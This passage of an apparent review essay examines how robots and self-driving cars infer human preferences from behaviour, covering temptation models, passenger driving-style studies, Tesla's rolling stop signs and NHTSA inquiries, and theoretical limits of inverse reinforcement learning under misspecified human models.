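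None of these methods can separate goals that always occur together. If the guest comes on half of the walks, grouping could recover a weight of $-0.2$ for the walks without the guest and $-1.2$ for the walks with the guest. If the guest comes on every walk, there is only one group, with a weight of $-1.2$. The methods also don't identify which intention a robot should adopt. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues have the robot act on an average of the groups' rewards, weighted by how well each explains the current trip, so a robot that correctly recognised a rushing driver would rush too.

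### Temptation and false belief on the same route

A person can also have conflicting preferences about a single choice, wanting one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds this conflict into its model of the human.

They use hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is $d$ steps away counts for only

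$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

of its full value, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. With $k = 1$ and a delay in days, \$100 now is worth 100 and \$110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the \$100. A month ahead, \$100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and \$110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind.

In the paper's main example, people walk through a small town to find lunch. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doughnut is worth 8 at first and $-2$ afterwards, while a vegetarian café is worth 2 at first and 8 afterwards. Without discounting, the café wins by 10 to 6. The doughnut shop is ten steps away, on the direct route to the café, which is two steps further on:

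| Where the person stands | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 7.00 | 2.67 |

Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of planner. A naive planner, Alice, expects her priorities to stay the same, so she sets off for the café and ends up in the doughnut shop. A sophisticated planner, Beth, knows she would go into the shop if she passed it. If a 14-step route to the café avoids the shop, she takes it, because it is worth 0.63 to her at the start.

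The model also allows for false beliefs. It represents what a person believes about the town as probabilities, which the person updates as they walk, and it infers tastes, beliefs and impatience together. The same route can then support quite different conclusions. In the paper's version of the town, there is a second doughnut shop closer to the start, and a noodle shop that may be closed:

| Explanation | Alice passes the nearer doughnut shop and stops at the further one | Beth takes the long way to the café |
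|---|---|---|
| Random error | She may prefer either | She may prefer either |
| Temptation | She prefers the café but gave in | She prefers the café and avoided the doughnuts |
| False belief | She wanted a doughnut and didn't know the nearer shop was open | She wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed |

If Alice gave in to temptation, her preference for the café can be neither weak nor very strong. With a weak preference, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and with a very strong one, she would have walked past the further shop.

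### How people judged the same routes

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements. In one experiment, 120 people had already seen the walker choose the café twice and knew that the walker had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people saw one of the two routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds matched the model's top three, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation for both the people and the model. The preference for temptation explanations therefore depended largely on background knowledge, and a robot that has just arrived in a home has little of it.

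In the last experiment, 50 people saw the same walker choose doughnuts twice and take the long route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so too. A model that didn't account for temptation would infer a preference for doughnuts and treat the café visit as noise.

The 54% that Evans and colleagues describe as a majority has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split. The result still suggests that many people don't simply count choices, because counting would have favoured doughnuts, but it is weaker support for this particular model of temptation. Because the walkers were fictional, the experiments measure agreement with human observers and not accuracy about anyone's real preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for future work.

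### Whether the act or the plan shows the preference

Evans and colleagues assume that the undiscounted total is what a person values, so they favour the considered plan over the impulse. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. A robot that learned only from this person's actions would predict them well and keep the cigarettes in stock. The argument for favouring the plan is that the person would reject this help on reflection, and acts on the impulse only because of when the choice comes up. Alice's options, for example, are as good at the door as they were at the start, and only the delay has changed.

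The opposing view, which economists call revealed preference, is that people show what they want by what they choose. Plans are easy to make when the temptation is far away, and people sometimes announce them to satisfy a doctor or a spouse. Alice may also have learned something on the way, such as how hungry she was. A person who cares more about today than tomorrow isn't obviously making a mistake, so treating the undiscounted total as the true preference is a moral assumption as well as a mathematical one. A robot allowed to explain away any choice as weakness could justify overruling people almost any time.

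The two views are closer for Beth, because she took the detour to protect a plan. With the invented numbers, she would accept a route of up to 16 steps to reach the café, so the length of the detour gives some indication of how much she values the plan. If a robot can rule out the noodle shop, both views support helping her avoid the doughnuts. For Alice, the only evidence of a plan is the first part of her walk, which is a much weaker reason to override the choice she made at the end of it.

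Many people have conflicting wishes at home. A resident may put the biscuits on the top shelf every morning to avoid eating them, then climb on a chair to get them every night, making an effort both times. The robot could ask which wish to help with, but the answer may depend on the time of day.

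## Driving logs: how people drive and how they want to be driven

Self-driving cars are trained on logs of people driving, but the people who buy these cars will be passengers. They may want the car to drive differently from how they drive themselves.

### What a driving log records

Driving logs mostly record movement. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns from drone recordings that give each vehicle's position 25 times a second, along with its speed and acceleration and a map of the lanes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic scenes, shows how vehicles moved but not what the drivers did to move them. A car that records its own driver can also log steering, pedal use and camera images.

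Driving logs don't show whether the driver was late, had noticed the cyclist, or would call the result good driving. Even conditions outside the car can be hard to recover. Tesla's *Article 39* acknowledges that the company's fleet-wide safety studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving complexity. These factors may influence when people switch on Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla makes the point about crash rates, but the same selection could distort training data. If people leave quiet motorways to the software and take over for roadworks, the human driving data will contain too many roadworks.

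Early systems used logs to predict routes. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) did so from taxi drivers' GPS records. As with the fence, a system that only predicts routes needs little information about why drivers chose them. Current systems also learn to steer and brake from logs, so they pick up a driving style: how closely to follow, how late to brake, how fast to turn. They then drive passengers in that style.

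### Riding with your own driving

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied that question with 15 students, 12 aged 18 to 24 and three aged 30 or 31. The students first drove in a simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. After practising, they spent 15 to 20 minutes on a 9.6-mile track with 14 driving tasks, such as merging onto an expressway between two cars or turning left on a green light. The researchers asked them to drive as they would on real roads and to treat speed limits as they usually did.

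At a later date, the students came back as passengers. They rode through six of the 14 tasks, which the researchers had combined into four tests, and they experienced each test in four styles:

- their own recorded driving
- an aggressive style
- a defensive style
- another participant's driving

None of the students knew that one of the styles was their own, and the researchers avoided the phrase "driving style" throughout. In a pilot, some people had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator's brakes and steering, so the researchers adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and the other cars, shuffled the order of the rides and smoothed the sideways wobbles out of the expressway recordings. For each test, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

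Basu and colleagues also scored each style's defensiveness by averaging measures such as the distance to the car in front, the braking distance before a junction and the speed through a turn. On this score, the students preferred significantly more defensive driving than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own in at least one test.

The preference depended on the situation. The difference was significant in only two of the four tests: changing lanes to get past a slow car while another car came up fast, and stopping at a light and turning left. In the first test, where the car ahead slowed down and forced a lane change, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. Several students had left more room there than the "defensive" car did, so they could hardly have chosen a gentler ride. One of them, while riding in a replay of their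 own driving, complained that the car had left more room than they would have.

That student was not unusual:

| Comparison | Matches in each test | Correlation of defensiveness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Style they preferred and style they thought was their own | 80–93% | 0.86 |
| Style they thought was their own and style that really was | 33–54% | 0.40 |

A random guess among the four styles would be right 25% of the time, so the students had some idea of how they drove, but not much. If asked, most would probably have said that a car should drive like them. But a car that copied their logs would often have given them a ride they liked less.

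The study was small, and its participants were students driving at a screen. The simulator didn't move, which may have dulled their sense of speed, and they were in no danger. The statistical test treated each person's choices in the four tests as independent, but choices by the same person tend to be correlated, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. The students could only pick the best of four rides, so the study shows the direction in which their preferences differed from their driving, but not their ideal style.

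A larger survey had similar results. In Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021), Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people about their own speed, lane changes, following distance and overtaking, and then what they expected of a self-driving car. Most wanted the car to drive like them but less aggressively, though people who trusted or somewhat trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted it to match their own driving.

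The survey relies on people's descriptions of their own driving, which the students in the simulator got wrong about half the time. It therefore compares the driving style people want from a car with the style they believe they have. The two studies differ on that comparison, because the students mostly wanted the style they believed was theirs. The survey's result for people who trust self-driving cars could explain the difference, if students who volunteer to ride in simulated ones tend to trust them. People may also ask for more caution on a questionnaire than they choose after experiencing the ride.

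### Asking the passenger

More driving data can't resolve whether a person wants to be driven the way she drives. Suppose a woman always drives 1.2 seconds behind the car in front, and a robot considers it equally likely that as a passenger she wants a gap of 1.2 seconds or 2 seconds. Her driving log would look the same either way, so the probability of each stays at 0.50 even after a thousand hours of driving.

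Now the robot lets her compare a ride at each distance. If the ride she prefers is worth 1 point more to her and the temperature is 1, the probability that she wants 2 seconds rises to 0.73 after she chooses the 2-second ride once, and to 0.95 after she chooses it three times.

Basu's thesis, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, uses comparisons like these. A choice between two rides provides far less information than a recorded drive, so Basu also asks people why they preferred one. In simulations and user studies, asking why led to more accurate estimates of people's preferences than comparisons alone. Basu also models preferences that change with the driving environment. The simulator study suggests this is necessary, since an answer about lane changes may not apply to left turns.

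The remedy deals with one confounder, the goals people have as drivers but not as passengers. It requires people to sit through or watch the alternatives, and it collects preferences only from the person in the car, though a nearby cyclist may also care about the following distance.

### Rolling through stop signs

Following distance is largely a matter of taste, but the law requires drivers to stop at stop signs. In August 2023, Elon Musk livestreamed a test drive of FSD version 12 with Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's driver-assistance software. Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* that at one junction the car slowed for a stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, according to data Tesla had analysed.

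Musk said on the same drive that the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, because the system learned from video of human drivers. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach* relays more detail from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. By early 2023, the neural network had analysed 10 million clips, which Tesla had selected for good driving. Musk told the staff in Buffalo who assessed the footage to train the system on what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

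If Elluswamy's figure is roughly right, selecting good drivers won't remove rolling stops, because good drivers roll through stop signs too. Someone assessing clips may also see a smooth roll through an empty junction as skilled driving. But the figure is a spoken claim from the company, and Kothari doesn't report what counted as a full stop. The percentage could change a lot if a car that slows to half a mile an hour counts as stopped.

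According to Musk, regulators insisted that the car obey stop signs, so Tesla "artificially" trained it to do so. The reports don't explain how. One possible method is to give the rare full stops more weight in training, but a made-up example shows why that is harder than it sounds.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 approaches to stop signs and only 50 full stops, which is 0.5%. For full stops to make up 95% of the training data by weight, each must count about 3,800 times as much as a rolling stop. But drivers often stop because something is in the way. Say that 40 of the 50 full stops happened on the 100 approaches where another vehicle was crossing. A behaviour-cloning system that can see whether the junction is empty would then learn the following:

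| Junction | Approaches in the log | Full stops in the log | How often the car stops after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle crossing | 100 | 40 | over 99.9% |
| Empty | 9,900 | 10 | 79% |

The car would still roll through one empty junction in five, although 95% of the behaviour in its weighted training data looks lawful. The engineers could fix this by weighting each kind of junction separately, but only if they knew which features made people stop. A police car parked round the corner, outside the camera's view, would cause the same problem without leaving any sign in the data.

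It is also unclear what rolling stops reveal about preferences. They suggest that drivers care more about saving a few seconds than about avoiding a fine, but some drivers may roll from habit, and some may want to be in a car that stops fully when a child is about to cross. Rolling stops also affect pedestrians, and a log of the driver's actions contains little information about what they want. Traffic law provides some of the information missing from the driver's behaviour.

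Some people would rather change the law. One comment under the blog post *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022) argues that places relying on yield signs and roundabouts have better safety records than the United States. That is a reasonable argument for replacing some stop signs but a weak one for letting cars ignore existing ones, since many other things affect a country's safety record.

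The title of that post refers to a rolling stop that Tesla had programmed on purpose. An earlier version of FSD let owners choose whether the car rolled through stop signs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, objected, and Tesla recalled the feature in early 2022. Posts by E.W. Niedermeyer, which the blog Observational Epidemiology (2022) collected, cite NHTSA as saying that the cars rolled at up to 5.6 mph, and Musk as saying about 2 mph.

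A programmed rolling stop looks the same to a bystander as one learned from human video, but engineers correct them differently. They can switch off the programmed one, whereas correcting the learned one means changing the training data or adding a rule. Tesla moved from programmed to learned driving in stages. Fortune (2025) reports that it switched city driving to the neural network early in 2024 and the rest at the end of that September.

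### What regulators have alleged

A traffic offence by a learned system is not necessarily the result of imitation. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged, covering an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The two most common allegations were that cars ran red lights and that they moved into lanes of oncoming traffic.

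By December, the count had grown. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter asking Tesla for data, mentions 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 reports that manufacturers must file after certain crashes. The letter's list of alleged violations covers red lights, wrong-way driving, improper use of lanes and railway crossings, but does not name stop signs separately. (The FSD investigation that NHTSA later upgraded to an engineering analysis, which Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes, is a different one, about poor visibility.)

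NHTSA does not attribute these violations to imitation, and simple copying of human habits doesn't explain some of them well. At least some of the cars in the red-light crashes appeared to stop completely and then drive into the junction while the light was still red, which few people do. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action.

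A less direct kind of imitation might explain the red-light violations that NHTSA describes. A network could learn from human drivers to move off when the cars beside it do, without watching any human run a red light. This rule fails when the next lane gets its own green arrow. Causal imitation methods try to remove this kind of correlation. But a car that misread the signal could also move off on red, and NHTSA's descriptions don't distinguish between these explanations.

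The cause is also unclear in more recent cases. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, and that Tesla's data confirm driver assistance was on. The car may have learned not to obey stop signs strictly, or it may have failed to detect this one. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a separate petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed past schools. Human drivers do too, but this doesn't show where the cars' behaviour came from.

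### Drivers who did not notice

People sometimes run stop signs because they don't see them. A robot that assumes the driver chose not to stop will infer that the driver cares little about stopping. This is the same mistake as in the example of the shopper who noticed only one pack of peanuts.

Banerjee and colleagues try to infer what a driver was paying attention to. They assume that people simplify a scene before they plan, keeping the objects that matter and leaving out the rest. For a set of noticed objects $C$ in a situation $s$, the model is

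$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\big(V(s, \pi_C) - |C| + H_\lambda(s, C)\big)$$

$V(s,\pi_C)$ is how well things really turn out if the driver plans as though only the objects in $C$ existed. The term $|C|$ is a penalty of one point for each object noticed. $H_\lambda$ is the driver's bias towards or against certain kinds of object, with strength $\lambda$. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may be biased towards ignoring ice.

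Suppose, using invented numbers, that noticing a patch of ice improves a driver's plan by 5 points. After the 1-point penalty is subtracted, an unbiased driver notices the ice with probability 0.98. A bias of $-10$ against ice reduces that to 0.002. If the ice lies beside parked cars and noticing it improves the plan by 40 points, even the biased driver is practically certain to notice it. The method looks for the biases that make the driver's recorded movements most likely.

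Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can't always reproduce a biased driver's behaviour by adjusting the reward. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 drives by someone with a bias against noticing ice, on a small grid where ice could make the car slip into other objects. They let IRL add a bonus for driving on ice, and fit the driver's randomness and how much the driver discounted the future. The original driver went over two icy patches about equally often, but the IRL version went over the first, largely avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

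Across 1,000 simulated drivers on the grid, the method estimated biases about ice and traffic cones fairly well, but did worse on parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that most drivers in the model notice parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on how they drive. In a real log, the most dangerous kinds of inattention may therefore be the hardest to measure.

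The researchers also tested the method on ten scenes from the Waymo dataset, in which the surrounding cars followed the paths of real traffic. They simulated 215 drivers, each of whom noticed only one other vehicle at a time, and recovered three biases about how that vehicle was moving. The method needed about 12 minutes of driving from each simulated driver, far less than a fleet collects.

No human driver's attention has been part of these tests, though, and the method assumes that the robot already knows the driver's reward function.

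That assumption matters at a stop sign, where the reward function is itself uncertain. A driver who rolled through may not have seen the sign, or may have seen it and not cared. Slowing down suggests that the driver saw it, but the driver may have slowed for a bend instead. Banerjee and colleagues leave it to future work to infer rewards and attention together and to test the method on people.

### Adding rules to imitation

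Geng and colleagues address a different confounder, the unwritten rules and obstacles that affect driving but don't appear on maps. Their system, DRIVE, learns a penalty for each small change in a vehicle's position and speed, which is low when the change resembles recorded human driving. A planner then looks for a quick route that keeps this penalty below a threshold and stays within limits the researchers wrote by hand, such as a top speed of 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) and a gap of at least 10 metres to the vehicle in front.

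In tests on recorded traffic, DRIVE succeeded in 86% of cases and broke its learned rules in 0.0%. That violation rate is weak evidence of good driving, because the rules come from the behaviour of the recorded drivers. If nearly all of them roll through a stop sign, the learned rules allow rolling. The training formula, as printed, also treats as constant a term that should penalise rules for allowing everything. Without that penalty, a rule that allows every movement would fit the data best, and nothing could violate it.

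The system's reinforcement learning step rewards the car whenever its movement stays within the learned rules. This can help the car recover from situations the logs don't cover, but it can't make the car stop more reliably than the people it learned from. For that, the reward has to include something from outside the logs, such as a penalty for failing to stop.

The size of the penalty matters if the training also keeps the car close to human behaviour. Suppose the car follows the model of habit, with human drivers' frequencies as the habitual ones. With a temperature of 1 and 99.5% of people rolling, a penalty of 5.3 points for rolling makes the car come to a full stop only half the time, and reaching 99% takes about 9.9 points. An engineer who tested a 5-point penalty might conclude that the car was ignoring the rule, when it was still rolling often because the training kept it close to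 what most drivers do.

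## What a wrong model of the person costs, and how to limit the damage

Each hidden cause makes the robot's model of the person wrong in a different way. Learning that model and the reward function together from the same behaviour would help, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the robot can't do this from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

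### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair: a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The robot sees only the result, $p(R)$, and has to work out both parts. If someone always walks on the pavement, both of these pairs fit:

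- They prefer the pavement and always do what they prefer.
- They prefer the grass and always do the opposite of what they prefer.

The general proof is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour anyway, so no observation can rule out any reward function. This holds even if the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

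A robot in this position has no safe option. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. For example, if one surface is worth 1 point and the other −1, and the robot can't tell which is which, the wrong choice scores 2 points less than the right one. The best it can do is toss a coin, which loses 1 point on average.

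The second pair looks absurd, and scientists usually rule out absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that in any reasonable programming language, the programs for absurd pairs are about as short as the program for any pair that fits the behaviour. In one such pair, the person wants nothing and just carries out the behaviour. In another, the person's only wish is to do whatever they were going to do. Given a program for the behaviour, a programmer can write either pair with a few extra lines. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's real reward function from its opposite.

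They also argue that the pair most of us would call reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each human bias and its strength. This part is only a conjecture. The reasonable pair might be long and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be long and still be the shortest description that works. Even then, the reversed pair would be only slightly longer than the reasonable one.

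Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, will narrow down the rest. They call these assumptions normative because no observation can supply them. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants.

Even a weak assumption helps a lot. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the walker takes the surface they prefer nine times in ten, and allows a 1% chance that they take the other surface nine times in ten. One walk on the pavement raises the robot's probability that they prefer the pavement from 0.50 to 0.89, and further walks bring it close to 0.99. The probability can't rise above 0.99 because that is the robot's confidence in the assumption.

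### A tiny bias that ruins the inference

In practice, a robot starts with a human model that is roughly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in that model can cause a large error in the reward. They measure the error in the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

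Here $\pi^*(a)$ is how often the person takes action $a$, and $\tilde\pi(a)$ is how often the model predicts it. The divergence is zero if the two are identical. If a fence always keeps the walker on the pavement, but the robot predicts the pavement only half the time, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Their first theorem covers tasks in which actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any recorded data and any human model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like but whose reward function is far from the one the robot infers. The squared error is more than half the largest possible.

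Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A preference parameter $\theta$, also between 0 and 1, sets which end of the range the person prefers. This person's $\theta$ is close to 0, but an odd bias makes numbers in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times as likely as they would otherwise be. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person picks a number in it only about three times in 10,000, and the divergence from the robot's model is about 0.006. The robot happens to see one of these rare picks, a 1, and wrongly infers that $\theta$ is close to 1.

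Such a person would be strange, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. With ten recorded choices, the robot would have to observe the person in the interval ten times in a row, which almost never happens. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible person, but it is weak evidence about real people.

### When a better model guarantees a smaller error

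The second theorem gives a guarantee in return for two assumptions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. The right side contains the average divergence over the situations $s$ that the person gets into. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared distance, which reduces the limit on the distance by about 29%.

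The first assumption is that a single reward function fits the data best. The second is strong log-concavity, and the constant $c$ measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues admit that ordinary tasks can violate this assumption. In one small grid, going up is the best move when the reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

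For the confounders in a household or driving log, the first assumption is the bigger problem. A walker kept off the grass by a fence does the same thing whatever they think of grass, so no single preference best explains their walks and the theorem doesn't apply.

Even where it applies, the guarantee can be very loose. Hong and colleagues work out how far the divergence can rise when the person misjudges how actions change the world. One of their test grids has five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98 (each step into the future multiplies a reward by 0.98). If the person thinks they slip 29% of the time when the true figure is 30%, their formula allows a divergence of up to 1,500. The fence produced a divergence of 0.69. So we need experiments to find out how large the errors really are.

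In three of these grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal past lava or settle for a smaller reward nearby. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily, without jumps, as the error in the robot's model of the person grew. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the robot has to infer where the pad is. There the simulated players either misjudged their thrusters or hadn't finished learning the game.

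For the human test, ten people played Lunar Lander and tended to misjudge gravity, crashing before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a behaviour-cloning policy on the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. They then built human models by mixing this policy with a near-perfect player in different proportions. The more of the cloned policy a model contained, the closer the robot came to the pad's real position.

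Hong and colleagues take this as a reason to keep improving human models, and I think the result supports about that much. But every model in the series lay on a straight line to the right answer, which the researchers already knew, and the robot had to infer only one number. Real improvements may not follow that line. Hong and colleagues also write that refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward, which is more than their theorem proves. The theorem shows that refinement lowers an upper bound on the error, but the error itself can still rise within that bound, so their result is compatible with Milli and Dragan's counterexample, in which the better predictor was worse at inferring goals.

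### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Skalse and Abate ask a stricter question, which is what errors in the human model still leave the robot with a reward function equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is. Under their strongest definition, two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all possible policies in the same order.

Their answer is that an error in the robot's model is tolerable only if the real person behaves exactly as the model would predict for some equivalent reward function. A wrong temperature passes this test. A person with a temperature of 2 acts just like a person with a temperature of 1 whose rewards are all half as large, and halving every reward doesn't change their ranking. The fence fails the test because it hides the difference between people who love grass and people who hate it.

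A yes-or-no test can't separate small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace it with a distance between reward functions that is at most 1, and is 0 when both functions rank all policies the same way. They conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring distance in parameter space. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a distant reward function without changing what the person wants. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together, yet they lead to opposite behaviour.

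The two papers seem to disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they differ in what they count as a large error. With a temperature of 1, a walker who prefers grass by 0.01 points uses it on 50.25% of walks. If some distraction lowers that to 49.75%, the robot infers the opposite preference, and the distance between the true and inferred reward functions is 1, the maximum. But the walker loses only 0.01 points each time the robot acts on this mistake. The error matters more if the robot later makes a choice that affects a lot of grass.

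### Irrational behaviour can say more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person can often be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. If someone always picks the better surface, the robot can't tell whether they prefer it by 1 point or by 10. A Boltzmann walker with a temperature of 1 picks the worse surface on 27% of walks if the difference is 1 point and on about one in 22,000 if it is 10, so the robot can infer the strength of the preference from how often they choose wrongly.

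Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They placed each simulated person in 20 small random environments and had a robot with the correct human model infer the reward. After 30 steps of behaviour, the robot could learn more about the reward from seven of the eight kinds of irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. The exception was a bias in how people feel gains and losses. The researchers compared each bias at its most helpful strength, so the result doesn't show that a typical bias would help.

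They also tested a simulated driver merging between two cars. A driver who plans far ahead merges in the same way however much they like speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed enough swerves off the road to overtake. The robot had four possible preferences to choose from:

| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Typical probability the robot gives to the true preference | Similarity of inferred and true reward (1 is a perfect match) |
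|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.350 |

With the most far-sighted driver, the robot did no better than a random guess.

These gains depend on the robot knowing about the bias. When Chan and colleagues gave the robot the ordinary Boltzmann model instead, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In the lawn example, a robot whose model leaves out the fence also does worse than one that keeps its prior. We can score each robot by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth, so lower is better. A robot that keeps its even odds about the ban scores 0.69. One that leaves out the fence and watches ten walks averages 3.5, if half of fenced lawns are forbidden.

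The robot didn't need a perfect model of the person, however. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still worked better than assuming the Boltzmann model, and so did assuming even the wrong kind of short-sightedness. This is probably the paper's most useful result for an engineer, who may know that people are short-sighted without being able to measure how much.

All the people in these tests were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that to score a robot on real people, researchers would need to know what those people want, and would have to infer it from behaviour or self-reports, with the same risk of error. The benefit is also limited to biases that make behaviour vary with preference, and a fence or a strong habit makes behaviour vary less.

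### Lowering confidence when nothing fits

One remedy is for the robot to detect when none of its candidate reward functions explains the person's behaviour well. The ordinary Boltzmann robot fixes the temperature in advance, but a robot can instead infer it along with the reward. If every candidate needs a high temperature to account for the behaviour, that suggests the real reason for the behaviour isn't among the candidates.

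A walker can reach the station across the grass (three minutes), along the pavement (six) or down a shady back lane (nine). The walker takes the lane on six hot days and the grass on four cool ones. The robot's model leaves out shade. As in the earlier fence example, it considers only whether the walker gains or loses a point for every three minutes of walking. With a fixed temperature of 1, the model gives a 98% probability that the walker enjoys long walks. If it instead starts with a 50% chance that trip length does not affect the choices, that probability falls to 57%, and the probability that trip length has no effect rises to 85%.

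This exposes hidden causes that make behaviour look erratic, such as a missing goal that matters on some days or information that the robot lacks, but not causes that make behaviour look consistent. Ten walks past a fenced lawn fit a ban on crossing it perfectly, so the robot has no reason to doubt its model. Users don't have to do anything extra, but the robot learns less from people who really are clumsy or changeable, because it can't tell their mistakes from its own ignorance. The doctors' missing blood-pressure readings posed the same problem.

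### Keeping every reward that fits

When several reward functions fit the expert's behaviour, the robot can keep them all. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from the set of all such functions. They consider a robot that must act somewhere new, perhaps under extra constraints, and sort existing methods by how they use the set.

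Suppose roadworks close the pavement, and the robot can either cross the lawn or take a detour with a 14-point penalty. A penalty of 2, 4 or 30 points for crossing the lawn would fit the recorded walks equally well.

| Method | What the robot does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any reward that fits | Depends on the pick | It crosses if it picks 2 or 4, and takes the detour if it picks 30 |
| Limit the worst mistake | Takes the detour | The detour wastes at most 12 points, while crossing could waste 16 |
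| Do best on average | Crosses | The average penalty is 12, less than the detour's 14 |

Lazzati and Metelli favour the average, which is both moderate and convenient. The total reward from a policy is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, so a robot can maximise the average result by averaging the reward functions first and then planning once. They call the averaged reward function the centroid.

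The average depends on how much weight each reward function gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that weighting all reward functions within a fixed range equally makes some behaviours more probable than others before the robot has seen anything. They choose weights that remove this bias and derive a formula for the centroid, which the robot can estimate from recordings alone. Treating all behaviours as equally probable at the start is also odd, though, because real people are much more likely to walk to the shops than to walk in circles.

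The procedure requires no extra effort from the user and handles ambiguity well. It can't expose a confounder, because it assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. If that model leaves out the fence, averaging only produces a milder version of the same mistake.

### Watching the same person under changed conditions

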